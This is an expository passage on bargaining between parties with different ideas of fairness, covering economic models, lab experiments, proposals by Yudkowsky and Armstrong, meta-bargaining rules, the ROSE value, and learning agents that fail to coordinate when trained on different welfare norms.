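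Even if both are sincere, it is odd that they ever end up with nothing. Ben judges a contract by its total, which is 100 for (50,50) and zero for a breakdown. If Ann wants the smaller payoff to be as large as possible, she values (40,120) at 40 and a breakdown at zero. Each should therefore prefer the other's contract to no contract. If they still fail to agree, perhaps each was waiting for the other to yield, as selfish bargainers also do, or perhaps one of them would rather have nothing than sign something unfair.

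### When an unfair agreement is worse than none

Birkeland and Tungodden, in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, model people of this second kind. Two people divide a fixed sum, so neither can appeal to a larger total. Each has a fairness view, which determines the share they claim as fair, and a weight, which measures how much fairness matters to them compared with money. Someone with a weight of zero accepts any share, while someone with a positive weight would rather get nothing than a share below some minimum. Birkeland and Tungodden assume that this minimum rises with the weight and approaches the share the person claims.

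Incompatible claims, which add up to more than the whole sum, can therefore leave no division that both people will accept. Suppose one person claims 60% and the other 50%, which is 10 points too much. If both care enough about fairness, each person's minimum will be within 4 points of their claim. The minimums are then at least 56% and 46%, or 102% together, so no division can satisfy both. The same is true of any excess, however small, if the weight each person gives to fairness is large enough.

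When two people's claims are compatible, such as 60% and 40%, there is always at least one division they can both accept. A 60–40 division gives each person exactly what they think is fair, and the model assumes that everyone prefers a fair share to nothing. As they put more weight on fairness, they reject more of the other divisions, until they will accept only the fair one.

To see how much fairness has to matter, we need a formula. Birkeland and Tungodden use

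$$u(x)=x-b(x-s)^2,$$

where *x* is the share a person gets, *s* is the share they claim and *b* is the weight. Disagreement is worth zero. Suppose, as an illustration of our own rather than theirs, that both people claim 0.75. An equal split gives each of them

$$0.5-b(0.25)^2=0.5-\frac{b}{16},$$

which is zero when *b* is 8. Any other division gives someone less than half, which that person likes even less. Once both weights exceed 8, therefore, no agreement is possible.

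The same calculation works for other claims. If both people claim the same share *s*, agreement becomes impossible when *b* exceeds 1/[2(*s* − 0.5)²].

| Share that each person claims | Weight above which they can't agree |
|---|---|
| 52.5% | 800 |
| 60% | 50 |
| 75% | 8 |
| 100% | 2 |

A small difference in fairness views should almost never prevent agreement, but a large one easily can. Birkeland and Tungodden think this could happen between real people, and cite two earlier studies in which the average weight on fairness, converted to their scale, was 6.0 and 7.7. In their own example, one person thinks 80% is a fair share for themselves, the other thinks 75% is, and both give fairness a weight of 8. The least they will accept is 54% and 50%, which adds up to more than 100%, so they can't agree.

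However, the two estimates of the weight lead to opposite predictions in this example, even though the claims are very far apart. With a weight of 7.7, the minimums add up to about 103% and the pair cannot agree, but with 6.0 they add up to 98% and the pair can.

The result also depends on how people feel about leaving with nothing. If they judged a share of zero by the same formula as any other share, its value would be −*bs*², less than that of any positive share up to *s*. Nobody would then refuse an offer for being too small. The model produces a breakdown only because people in it resent an unfair agreement more than leaving with nothing. Birkeland and Tungodden acknowledge that this assumption is controversial. It is plausible when signing feels like approving an injustice, but much less so for someone who needs the money.

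Some of the formula's other predictions are hard to believe. Someone with a weight of 8 who claims only 25% would turn down 60% as too generous and take nothing. The amount of money also has no effect on whether someone refuses a given share. Birkeland's earlier *Fairness motivation in bargaining* (2011) multiplies the whole formula by the sum at stake, so a person who refuses 49% of £10 also refuses 49% of £10 million.

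### Why people hold on to their principles

In the model, caring about fairness can get a bargainer more money. Suppose someone who claims 75% of the money bargains with a selfish person and they follow Nash's rule. If she puts no weight on fairness, she gets half. With a weight of 4 she gets about 65%, and with a weight of 8 about 68%, because the selfish person gives up money to keep her from walking away.

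If both people claim 75% and have a weight of 4, however, they split the money equally, just as two selfish people would. Each could do better by caring a little more about fairness than the other, but if both weights rise above 8, they get nothing. A bargainer therefore has a reason to become, or seem, more principled, even though the pair would be safer if both cared less.

### Dividing money that two people earned

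Birkeland (2010), in *Negotiation under possible third party settlement*, gave people grounds for conflicting claims. Norwegian business students copied text for ten minutes and then learned whether, by luck, they would earn 0.75 or 1.50 kroner per correct word. Pairs pooled their earnings and took turns proposing how to divide them. Every refusal shrank the pool by 4%, and there was no deadline.

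Suppose one student types 400 words at the low price and earns 300 kroner, while another types 300 words at the high price and earns 450. They have 750 kroner to divide, and there are at least three plausible views of what division would be fair.

| Fairness view | Student who typed 400 words | Student who typed 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 375 | 375 |
| What each person's typing earned | 300 | 450 |
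| In proportion to words typed | 429 | 321 |

If each student adopts the view that pays best, their claims add up to 879 kroner, or 129 more than they have.

In 15 of the negotiations without outside help, the two students had typed the same number of words at the same price, so every view recommended equal shares. All 15 pairs split the money equally. In the other 97, the words or the prices differed, and 51% of the agreements were unequal. No pair refused to agree altogether, but 22 of the 97 negotiations lasted more than five rounds, by which time at least 15% of the money was gone. Only one of the 15 lasted that long. (With so few negotiations in the smaller group, the difference could be chance.)

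Conflicting views therefore delayed agreement rather than preventing it, as the model predicts for differences of this size. The two students above would be unable to agree only if both had weights above about 68.

Afterwards, only 4% of the students chose equal division as the fairest principle for such cases, yet almost half of the 97 negotiations ended in an equal split. Birkeland and Tungodden report that this was the typical result when bargaining went on for many rounds. An equal split was probably acceptable to both sides once neither could win the argument about words and prices.

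### Fairness views that suit their owners

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein argued in the 1990s that bargainers unconsciously adopt views of fairness that favor their own side, and that this self-serving bias helps to explain why negotiations fail. Such a bias is harder to deal with than a bluff. A bargainer who only pretends to deserve 75% can drop the claim when it stops working, but one who believes it will feel cheated by 60%. He might even give up money for his principle, which would show that he is sincere but not that he is impartial.

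In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2003) followed such views through a whole negotiation. They told 45 pairs of students in Vienna to imagine that they headed two departments of a firm with 2,490 points to spend on their salaries. Whoever did better on a general knowledge quiz earned a claim to 1,660 points, and the other earned a claim to 830. A roll of the dice then nearly always cut the budget to 2,050 points, worth about €15, and each pair had 15 minutes to agree on how to split it. If they failed, they got only their show-up fee.

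Before bargaining, each student privately stated what split a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. Quiz winners said on average that the winner should get 64.0% of the money, and losers said 61.6%. The difference is small and might be due to chance. Most losers evidently didn't persuade themselves that an equal split was fair, although it would have paid them more. But losers were more inclined than winners to attribute the quiz result to luck.

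Losers who made an opening offer thought that the winner deserved about 61% but offered only 52%. Winners who opened thought that they deserved 67% and asked for 72%. Unlike a private opinion, an offer could affect how much the bargainer received. Still, almost half of the losers' messages about fairness supported a larger share for the winner because of the quiz, and winners averaged 60.5% in the final agreements. These losers were supporting a claim that would reduce their own share, which is good evidence that they accepted it.

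In 23 pairs, the shares the two students thought fair for themselves added up to more than the whole sum. When such pairs agreed, they took 737 seconds on average, compared with 435 for the others. They also made smaller and later concessions.

The link with failure is much weaker. Seven pairs failed to agree, 16% of those bargaining for real money. Their fairness views differed by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points among the pairs who agreed, but with only seven failures this could easily be chance. The contrast in opening offers was clearer, with a gap of 28 points in the pairs who failed and 14 in those who agreed. Gächter and Riedl conclude that fairness views affected failure indirectly, through offers and concessions. They may be right, but the winners' opening offers had no clear relation to what they thought fair, so ordinary hard bargaining may have caused some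 of the failures. In Birkeland and Tungodden's model, a gap of 5 points would need weights of around 800 to make agreement impossible.

In this experiment, winners who thought they deserved more earned more, even counting the pairs who ended with nothing.

### What reduced the conflict

If self-serving views of fairness cause failures to agree, people should agree more easily when they decide what is fair before they know which side they will be on. Gächter and Riedl tested this with another 22 pairs by asking about fairness before the quiz, a procedure adapted from Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues. Future winners and losers now gave nearly identical answers, but 23% of the pairs failed to agree, no better than the original 16%. The pairs that did agree took slightly longer than before.

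The bias was small to begin with, so removing it could not have achieved much. The students also learned their roles before they bargained, and their earlier answers no longer predicted anything they did. Gächter and Riedl suspect that the students formed new opinions once they knew what they stood to gain. If so, an impartial judgment made in advance helps only when people still feel bound by it as bargaining starts.

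An outside judge did more in Norway. In a second version of his experiment, Birkeland let either student break off the negotiation at any time and ask a third student to decide, at a cost of 5% to each side. Negotiators used this option in only 15 of 96 cases, but its presence changed how they bargained:

| | No third party | Third party available |
|---|---|---|
| First offers refused | 45% | 19% |
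| Average number of rounds | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Money lost to delay and fees | 8% | 3% |
| Equal splits | 56% | 34% |

First offers now followed the number of words each student had typed, which they had hardly done before. All six student judges preferred to divide the money in proportion to words. The negotiators didn't know this, but they may have guessed it. An extravagant demand also made less sense when the other person could take it to a judge. The possibility of a judgment therefore saved money by favoring one view of fairness over the others, so it is less welcome to someone who thinks that view is wrong.

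Earlier experiments had usually found the opposite, with more than twice as many disputes when arbitration was available. In one, by Ashenfelter and colleagues, bargainers who missed the deadline got an arbitrator's award instead of losing everything, so they risked less by holding out. Birkeland's students could call in the judge immediately but had to pay to do so.

More information doesn't reliably help bargainers agree. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2022), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, found that it increased agreement when there was little to gain from a deal but could reduce it when there was a lot to gain, partly because it brought out conflicting preferences about fairness.

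### Honor and interest

The political theorist Jon Elster thought that conflicts between norms are harder to settle than conflicts between interests. In a passage from *The Cement of Society* (1989) that Birkeland and Tungodden quote, he calls self-interest "a mild if mean-spirited passion". He thinks that people who argue from norms are defending their honor, and that this can drive them to harm themselves. They can compromise if at least one of them lets self-interest prevail.

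The Norwegian students fit this description fairly well. As refusals reduced the money left to divide, many accepted an equal split that hardly any of them considered the fairest division. Someone determined to defend the value of her typing, however much money she lost, would have kept refusing.

But self-interest can also prevent agreement. Some of Galeotti and colleagues' pairs left with nothing because both people held out for the larger prize. And a shared norm can help people agree, because it leaves them less to argue about than if they only wanted money. In Vienna, a shared belief that whoever scored higher on the quiz deserved more helped people accept an unequal division.

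Birkeland and Tungodden suggest that self-interest may be more common in societies where people hold many different fairness views, because encouraging it would reduce conflict. They don't test this hypothesis. It seems most plausible when a bargainer's interest and principle conflict, as when Ann argues for Ben to have the 120. A union that believes in high wages and an employer who believes in low ones would find it harder to agree, because each would have to give up money as well as a principle.

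## Ways to deal with someone who has a different idea of fairness

If Ann and Ben hold different principles of fairness and neither gives in, both get nothing. But giving in teaches other people to claim more. Several writers have looked for a policy that saves part of what the two could have gained without rewarding anyone for an inflated idea of what they deserve.

### A worse deal for both

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) starts from a prisoner's dilemma played four times. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Over the four rounds, each player therefore gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. The players are programs that can read each other's code, so each knows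 what the other will accept.

Suppose Ben will cooperate in only three rounds and expects Ann to cooperate in all four. She would get 9 and he would get 14. That is better for her than 8, but Yudkowsky thinks she should refuse, because anyone who could see that she would accept (9,14) would never offer her (12,12).

Suppose Ben honestly thinks (11,13) is fair and isn't trying to take advantage of Ann. He finds (12,12) as insulting as she finds (9,14). (In this exact game he couldn't get 13, because each point Ann gives up brings him only two thirds of a point. The rest of this example assumes that points trade one for one.) If Ann accepts (11,13), Ben gains a point by having a different view of fairness. Yudkowsky suggests that she accept something like (10,11) instead. Ben then gets 11, less than the 12 he would have had by agreeing with her. He can accept this too, because Ann gets 10,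 less than the 11 he thought she deserved. Neither profits from disagreeing, and both get more than 8.

Ann's policy is to accept less than her fair share only if Ben also gets less than what she considers his. To carry it out, they can each write a list of concessions. Yudkowsky's example of such a list begins (100,100), (98,99), (96,98), so at each step the person who wrote the list loses 2 points and the other person loses 1. Following the same pattern, with Ann's points first in each pair, Ann's list is (12,12), (10,11), (8,10), and Ben's is (11,13), (10,11), (9,9). Both lists contain (10,11), so they sign that.

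If Ben thought (10,14) was fair, his list would be (10,14), (9,12), (8,10), and they would meet at (8,10). As his claim rises from 12 to 13 to 14, his payoff falls from 12 to 11 to 10.

The worse deal must leave Ben worse off even after counting what he can get elsewhere. Yudkowsky imagines offering a buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price. This doesn't penalize the buyer if he can get the other half next door on the same terms. Ann also needs an idea of what is fair before she can write her list. Yudkowsky doesn't supply one but assumes a "magical" solution, because utilities have no common unit in which to divide them evenly.

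### Giving each side what the other thinks it deserves

Stuart Armstrong, replying to Yudkowsky's post, proposed a simpler rule in which each person gets what the other thinks that person deserves. Ann thinks Ben deserves 12, and Ben thinks Ann deserves 11, so the result is (11,12). Each gets one point more than at (10,11), and again neither gains by making a larger claim.

Under this rule, though, Ben gets 12 whether he says that Ann deserves 12, 11 or 8, so he has no incentive to give a reasonable number. One commenter imagined "pirates", who maximize their own payoff and break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other person. A pirate in Ben's position would say that Ann deserves 8. Even if Ben weren't a pirate, he could threaten to say 8 unless Ann did him a favor, since carrying out the threat wouldn't lower his own payoff.

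A small penalty gives Ben a reason to behave. Suppose Ann takes a tenth of a point from him for every point she falls short of 12. If he says she deserves 8, he now loses 0.4 points.

Yudkowsky was more worried about people who give in. Suppose a few people will accept (11,13). Under Armstrong's rule, Ben loses nothing against Ann by claiming 13, and he gains a point whenever he meets one of these people, so everyone has a reason to claim 13. When two people who claim 13 meet, each thinks the other deserves 11, so they end up with (11,11) and waste 2 of the 24 points.

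With a penalty of half a point, Ben loses at least half a point if he claims 13 against someone like Ann, and he still gains 1 against someone who gives in. Claiming 13 therefore leaves him better off on average only if more than a third of the people he meets give in. The table compares four penalties. The second column is for two people who disagree honestly and apply the same penalty.

| Points Ben loses for each point Ann falls short | Result of an honest disagreement | Proportion who must give in before claiming 13 pays |
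|---|---|---|
| 0 (Armstrong's rule) | (11,12) | Any |
| 0.1 | (10.9,11.9) | 9% |
| 0.5 | (10,11) | 33% |
| 0.75 | (8,9) | 43% |

Ann loses little by imposing a small penalty, but she loses much more as she increases it. At 0.75, she gets no more than she would have had without cooperating. If she mostly meets honest people who disagree with her, she should keep the penalty low. The commenter who imagined the pirates called punishment the "training wheels" of cooperation, which well-informed and trusting bargainers would hardly need.

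Both methods also leave points unclaimed, and the two people will be tempted to split them afterwards. If they split the 1 point left at (11,12), they end up with (11.5,12.5), and Ben gains half a point from his skewed claim. Splitting the 3 points left at (10,11) has the same result. The methods therefore deter exaggeration only if both people can refuse an obvious improvement. Armstrong acknowledged that negotiating over such improvements would make blackmail possible again.

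*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns Yudkowsky's idea into a formal procedure for any number of players. Each player has a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The players choose an outcome that is Pareto efficient among those in everyone's fair set. The main result is that such an outcome always exists, provided each player can respond to whatever the others do without being exploited, and these responses satisfy a continuity condition.

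One of its examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player and mutual defection is worth 0. Each player thinks it deserves special treatment and should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1, each player takes a tenth of a unit from the other. In the best outcome that both accept, they cooperate about 77% of the time, so each still gets about 77% of what full cooperation would bring.

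In another example, the first player considers any outcome fair as long as he cooperates, and the second refuses only to cooperate more than the first does. Both then accept every outcome in which the first player cooperates, even one in which the second always defects. The procedure doesn't determine which of these outcomes they reach, and it can protect people only from what they themselves regard as exploitation.

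### Refusing at random

Ann can offer (10,11) only if a deal like it is available. Two siblings who must either sell a house or let one of them keep it may have no slightly worse deal to offer. In that case, a chance of getting nothing can replace the slightly worse deal.

In another reply to Yudkowsky, a commenter suggested that Ann accept (11,13) with 80% probability and otherwise leave them both with 8. Ben then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as he would get from (12,12), the deal she thinks fair. Ann expects 10.4. If she accepts slightly less often, Ben does better by offering (12,12).

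To find the right probability in general, let *y* be what Ben would get from his own proposal, *f* what Ann thinks he should get, and *d* what he gets if they don't agree. If she accepts with probability *p*, his proposal brings him less than the fair deal when

$$py+(1-p)d<f, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{f-d}{y-d}.$$

Suppose Ann and Ben have 10 to divide and each claims 6 as a fair share. If both insist, they get nothing. If Ben offers Ann 4 and keeps 6, he is asking for 2 more than she thinks he deserves. She must accept less than 4/6 of the time, so that he expects slightly less than the 4 he could have had by asking for what she thinks is fair. If she accepts 65% of the time, he expects 3.9 and she expects 2.6, for a total of 6.5 instead of 0. To keep his expected share just under 4 when he demands more, she accepts less than half the time if he asks for 8, and less than 40% of the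 time if he asks for all 10.

If Ben dislikes risk, she can accept his higher demand more often. Suppose his utility is the square root of what he gets. An 82% chance of 6 is then worth about as much to him as a sure 4, so she could accept 81% of his demands for 6 and still give him a reason to ask for 4.

The policy is harder to follow than to calculate. When the draw tells Ann to refuse, she gives up 4 by obeying it, and if Ben suspects that she will sign anyway, he has no reason to lower his demand. If she draws in private, he also can't tell whether she is following the draw or refusing whenever she is annoyed. A die they can both see would settle that doubt, but she could still ignore the result. Yudkowsky's programs avoid both problems because they can read each other's code. People would instead need a reputation for doing what they announce.

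### What refusal costs a sincere maximizer

Suppose Ann thinks (50,50) is fair, Ben proposes (40,120), and disagreement leaves both with nothing. For Ben to expect less from his proposal than the 50 he would get from equal shares, Ann must accept it less than 50/120 of the time, or about 42%. If she accepts it 40% of the time, she expects 16 and he expects 48. Their expected total is 64, compared with 100 from equal shares and 160 if she always accepted his proposal.

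With this policy, a stubborn pair gets something instead of nothing, but the result is poor if Ben would have accepted (50,50) anyway. The policy's value is that it deters Ben from making some proposals, because he knows how she will respond.

A selfish Ben gives way because asking for 120 would get him 48 on average, less than the 50 he gets from an equal split. If he sincerely cares about the total, he gives way because the expected total would be 64 rather than 100, and a much milder policy would have been enough. If Ann accepted (40,120) 60% of the time, the expected total would be 96, so a sincere maximizer would still propose (50,50), but a selfish man would expect 72 and keep asking for 120. When the 120 would go to Ben himself, Ann can't tell which kind of man he is, as the previous section explained, so she has to use the harsher policy on both. Because selfish people talk like maximizers,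 a sincere maximizer loses 60 points of the total he cares about in every such bargain.

He could use the same policy on her. By his standards she deserves 40 and is asking for 50, so under the policy he would accept (50,50) less than 80% of the time. But he wants a large total, and each refusal loses 100 points, so he should sign unless he expects his refusals to change enough later bargains to make up for the loss. An equal-splitter who is willing to refuse will therefore usually get an equal split from a maximizer who considers one bargain at a time.

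He has a better option if (120,40) is also available, because he can suggest a coin toss or taking turns. Either gives each of them 80 on average, which is more than Ann would get under (50,50), so she can always accept. The policy leaves him worse off only when every unequal contract favors the same person and he has no money to compensate her.

This approach also requires Ann to refuse more often when refusing wastes more. If Ben proposes (49,1000) instead of (50,50), she must accept less than 5% of the time, and even at 5% the expected total is only about 52. As before, this is very hard to defend unless she has reason to doubt that Ben would really gain 1,000.

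From Ben's point of view, Ann is threatening to destroy 160 points unless she gets 10 more. One commenter considered whether a policy of punishing unfairness was "pure blackmail", and in Ben's case the charge is somewhat persuasive. Ann's refusals protect her from exploitation if (50,50) is the fair outcome, but if (40,120) is fair, she is demanding more than her share. The calculation of probabilities cannot settle which outcome is fair.

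### Bargaining over the rule

Ann and Ben might avoid this by treating the choice of a rule as a bargain in its own right. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit van Damme with the first model of bargainers who hold different notions of fairness. In his *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), the procedure runs as follows:

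1. Each party names a bargaining rule.
2. Each demands what its own rule would give it.
3. If the demands are incompatible, the parties strike out every agreement that gives either of them more than it demanded.
4. They apply the same two rules to the agreements that remain, and repeat.

In the fuel example, A values every litre equally, while B's utility rises more slowly as B's share grows. Nash's rule gives A 40 and B 69.3, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives A 37.1 and B 74.2. Suppose A names Nash's rule and B names the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, so A demands 40 and B demands 74.2. They then strike out every outcome that gives either of them more than they demanded, which lowers the most A can get from 60 to 40 and the most B can get from 120 to 74.2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule depends on these maximums, so B's demand falls to 71.6. It falls to 70.4 in the next round and keeps falling towards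 69.3.

A's demand stays at 40 throughout. Nash's rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so removing agreements it wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the one it selects. B therefore gains nothing by naming the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule instead. If both had named that rule, A would have gained by switching to Nash's. Van Damme proved that Nash's rule is the only one that both parties can name in every bargaining problem without either having a reason to switch.

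The procedure favors Nash's rule from the start, though it looks neutral. It works by removing options, and Nash's rule is the one unaffected by their removal. Van Damme also admitted only rules that satisfy scale invariance, efficiency, symmetry and a condition on attitudes to risk. This restriction excludes both the egalitarian and the utilitarian rule, so an equal-splitter and a maximizer couldn't propose the rules they disagree about. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, uses a different procedure that admits every rule and any number of parties, and it still supports Nash's rule.

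Other procedures favor other rules. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies a procedure of Chun's so that only the egalitarian rule is always safe to name, and *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) belongs to the same literature. A party who understands this will argue about the procedure instead of the rule. An equal-splitter would propose the version that favors equal gains, and the two parties would be no closer to agreement.

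Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found a more practical fault in van Damme's procedure, that it can end in an inefficient agreement, and proposed a modified version. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, avoid waste by improving the disagreement point at every stage until no gain remains. Armstrong's (11,12) illustrates such a step. If Ann and Ben guaranteed each other at least those payoffs, they would have only 1 point left to argue about, compared with 8 from (8,8). But whatever they did with that point, Ben would get at least the 12 that Ann thought fair, and any part of the point he received would reward his larger claim.

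People who can't agree on a principle may still agree on a way of making offers. In *Compromise by "multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026), two people take turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose. If both look ahead and pursue their own interests, they always reach a particular efficient compromise. Neither has to accept the other's idea of fairness. However, the compromise depends on putting both people's preferences on a common scale, and an equal-splitter might want to do that differently from a maximizer.

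### Threats and the ROSE value

A rule can also go wrong by rewarding whoever can do the most damage. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* discusses this problem for the CoCo value, a rule for people who can pay each other. The CoCo value starts from an imaginary fight in which each side tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's.

Suppose Ben alone chooses between two plans. The first gives Ann 10 and Ben 40, and the second gives Ann 50 and Ben 30. The second has the larger total, so they should choose it and use a payment to divide the 80. Under the CoCo value, Ben gets half of the 80 plus half of the largest lead over Ann he could secure in a fight. That lead is 30, from the first plan, so he gets 55 and Ann gets 25. If he then acquires a weapon that can destroy 100 of Ann's points without losing any of his own, his lead becomes 130. Ann now has to pay him 75, which leaves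 him with 105 and her with −25, so the rule gives everyone a reason to build weapons.

The ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"), proposed in 2022, is designed to remove that reason. It averages the results of letting each person in turn move first and take as much as possible while leaving the other just enough to cooperate. In this example, Ben could get 40 by choosing his favorite plan, so Ann pays him 10 to choose the other plan and both end up with 40. The weapon makes no difference, because hurting Ann doesn't increase what Ben can get by choosing his favorite plan.

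When Ben alone decides and Ann can only pay, the ROSE value leaves her with everything beyond the 40 he could have had anyway. A baker who has already baked a loaf and has no use for it would sell it for a cent, however hungry the customer. If he agreed on a price before baking, he would only cover his costs. The outcome is less harsh when a deal needs both people's consent. If a seller values an item at $5 and a buyer values it at $13, the ROSE value sets the price at $9, as the usual rules do.

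In a bargaining problem, the ROSE value always leaves both people at least as well off as they would be if a coin toss decided who chose the agreement. If the options are 50 each, or 40 for Ann and 120 for Ben, Ann would choose the first and Ben the second, so the toss is worth an average of 45 to her and 85 to him. No available lottery is better for both, so the ROSE value selects the toss itself.

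The calculation can start from Armstrong's rule. Ann's favorite contract gives Ben 50, and Ben's favorite gives Ann 40. If each insists that the other get no more than that, they end up at (40,50). They then share the gain from moving to an efficient agreement equally. On this menu 1 point of Ann's trades for 7 of Ben's, so 5 more for her counts as equal to 35 more for him, and they reach (45,85). Neither can gain by adopting a more skewed idea of fairness, because the rule already starts from the most selfish claim each could make.

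Lowering what Ann would get without a deal doesn't change this result. Her fallback matters only if it limits what Ben could ask for. With an outside offer worth 44, she would reject anything less, so the most Ben could expect from a lottery she would accept is 92. The recommended result would then be (47,71), halfway between (50,50) and (44,92).

It is unclear whether two people would accept (45,85). Ann would rather hold out for 50, and none of Galeotti and colleagues' pairs used rock-paper-scissors to choose from a similar menu. Someone who favors equal splits might also object that the toss gives Ben's claim to the 120 the same weight as her own claim to an equal share.

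Some bargaining problems have several ROSE outcomes, and the parties may disagree about which to choose. They can bargain again over that choice, and each person's new fallback is what they would get from the ROSE outcome that is worst for them. The amount in dispute should shrink with each round, but the proposal does not include a proof that this always works.

Its protection against threats is also incomplete. It protects Ann from a weapon that would do the same damage whatever she did, but Ben can still profit by threatening to hurt her unless she gives him what he wants. His profit depends on how much he would gain by carrying out the threat, not on how much it would hurt her. If carrying it out would make him 10 better off and her 100 worse off, she can give him 10 to drop it and keep the rest of the gain. A rule that ignored every conditional threat would protect her better here, but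 it would also ignore her own random refusals, which destroy value only when Ben asks for more than she thinks fair.

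## Artificial agents that follow different norms

Someone who plans to refuse unfair offers may lose her nerve when one arrives, but a program will refuse if it was designed to. Two programs can therefore follow different ideas of fairness more reliably than two people can. Stastny and colleagues described the danger in 2021. Suppose two companies each train a system to negotiate for them, and each wants its system to cooperate. One trains for the largest total and the other for equal payoffs. When the systems first negotiate with each other, each does what it was trained to do, and both companies get nothing.

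Both companies could truthfully advertise their systems as cooperative. Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, warn that researchers use "cooperation" for anything from sharing information to having identical goals, and that observers often mistake good coordination between agents for moral agreement.

### Two games with more than one good outcome

Much of the earlier research on cooperation between learning agents used games like the prisoner's dilemma, where everyone agrees on what counts as cooperation. Stastny and colleagues made two games in which fair-minded agents could disagree.

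The simpler game is an uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky, a standard game in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. They choose repeatedly, without conferring. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft of the work by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, sets the payoffs at (4,1) if both choose Bach, (2,2) if both choose Stravinsky and nothing if they choose differently. Bach has the largest total, and Stravinsky gives equal payoffs. Switching evenly between them gives an average of (3,1.5), which has the largest product and is therefore Nash's choice. Neither player can gain by cheating, so two agents fail only when they aim for different concerts.

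If the payoffs for Stravinsky were (1,4) instead, a coin toss between the concerts would be acceptable under every impartial welfare function. With (2,2) there is no such easy answer, but some outcomes are still indefensible. For example, every impartial welfare function ranks (15,10) above (1,11).

In the other game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid and collect coins. They must step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and it benefits one of them more than the other. A "disagreement coin" is red or blue, and only the agent of that color can take it. Their total payoff is largest if they always collect the cooperation coin. Under a welfare function that also gives weight to equality, the agent who benefits less can sometimes take a coin of its own color instead.

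The agents learned by one of two methods. In learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), each agent adjusts its behavior in small steps, taking into account how each step will affect what the other agent learns. The designer does not specify an outcome to aim for. In the other method, a form of tit-for-tat, the designer picks a welfare function, and the agent learns to maximize it and to punish a partner that stops cooperating. Stastny and colleagues used two welfare functions, the total and the total minus a penalty for inequality.

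### Partners and strangers

Researchers can test such agents in self-play, where each agent meets the partner it trained with, or in cross-play, where it meets an agent from a separate training run. Cross-play more closely resembles an encounter between agents built by different companies.

Over 40 training runs of the concert game, LOLA agents averaged (2.69, 1.34) with their own partners and (1.30, 0.70) with strangers, so the total fell by about half. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with strangers as well as with their own partners. The LOLA agents all had the same designer, method and payoffs. In the concert game, some pairs had happened to settle on Bach, some on Stravinsky and some on alternating, and they probably learned to punish anything else. Nothing like temperament contributed to these differences in norms.

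The tit-for-tat agents show what happens when designers choose the norms.

| Welfare functions | Partners from one training run | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the total | (3.97,1.01) | (3.87,0.97) |
| Both follow equality | (2,2) | (2,2) |
| One follows each | – | (0,0) |

Strangers with different welfare functions earned almost nothing in a game of 100 steps, even when each followed the norm that favored the other. Ann and Ben could easily have ended such a disagreement, but the agents never reacted to it because choosing a different concert didn't count as cheating. In the coin game, the tit-for-tat agents made the opposite mistake and sometimes punished a partner's attempt at equality as if it were cheating.

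The coin game provides little evidence about LOLA, though, because nearly all the LOLA agents there leaned towards equality. The researchers labeled those that came slightly closer to maximizing the total "utilitarian", but the two groups barely differed, and mixing them did little extra harm.

Stastny and colleagues also prove a limit on how well firm agents can do. Suppose that in the concert game the first agent favours the largest total and the second favours equality. If the first could get more than 2 by insisting on Bach, it would gain by insisting, and the second would be exploitable. By the same reasoning, the second can get no more than 1 by insisting on Stravinsky. Two unexploitable agents can therefore reach (2,1) at best, for example by attending each concert together a third of the time and missing each other the rest. Armstrong's rule would give the same result, because each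 agent gets what the other's norm allots to it. Their total of 3 is less than the 4 or 5 they could have had by sharing a norm, but more than the zero they would get by always missing each other.

### Agents with a list of norms

A natural remedy is to give each agent several acceptable norms. Stastny and colleagues modified the tit-for-tat agent so that it starts with one welfare function from a list. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent draws again from the list instead of punishing. It still punishes partners that seem to be cheating. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no welfare function in common.

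The draft describes a simpler version in which both agents announce their lists of norms and then follow one drawn at random from those on both lists. The payoffs in the concert game are as follows.

| First agent's list | Second lists the total | Second lists equality | Second lists both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | (4,1) | (0,0) | (4,1) |
| Equality | (0,0) | (2,2) | (2,2) |
| Both | (4,1) | (2,2) | (3,1.5) |

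(The draft's discussion puts the failed outcome at (1.0,0.3), which doesn't match its own table.)

Listing more norms can only help an agent whose partner lists one, but it lowers the agent's payoff when the partner lists both. If the second agent lists both norms, the first gets 4 by listing only the total and 3 by listing both. If the first lists both, the second gets 2 by listing only equality and 1.5 by listing both. Each agent therefore has a reason to list only its preferred norm when the other lists both, but if both agents do this, they get nothing.

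With these payoffs, an agent does better by stubbornly listing only its favorite norm if fewer than a third of its potential partners are stubborn too. If exactly a third of the agents on each side are stubborn, one pair in nine fails to agree, and the average total is 4 instead of the 4.5 that flexible agents would share. Graded concessions or random refusals would reduce the incentive to be stubborn but, as usual, would waste part of the gain.

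The agents' task in these experiments was easy because they had access to each other's payoffs and someone had written their lists by hand. Stastny and colleagues hoped that later agents would be able to discuss which principles to use.

### What changes when agents can talk

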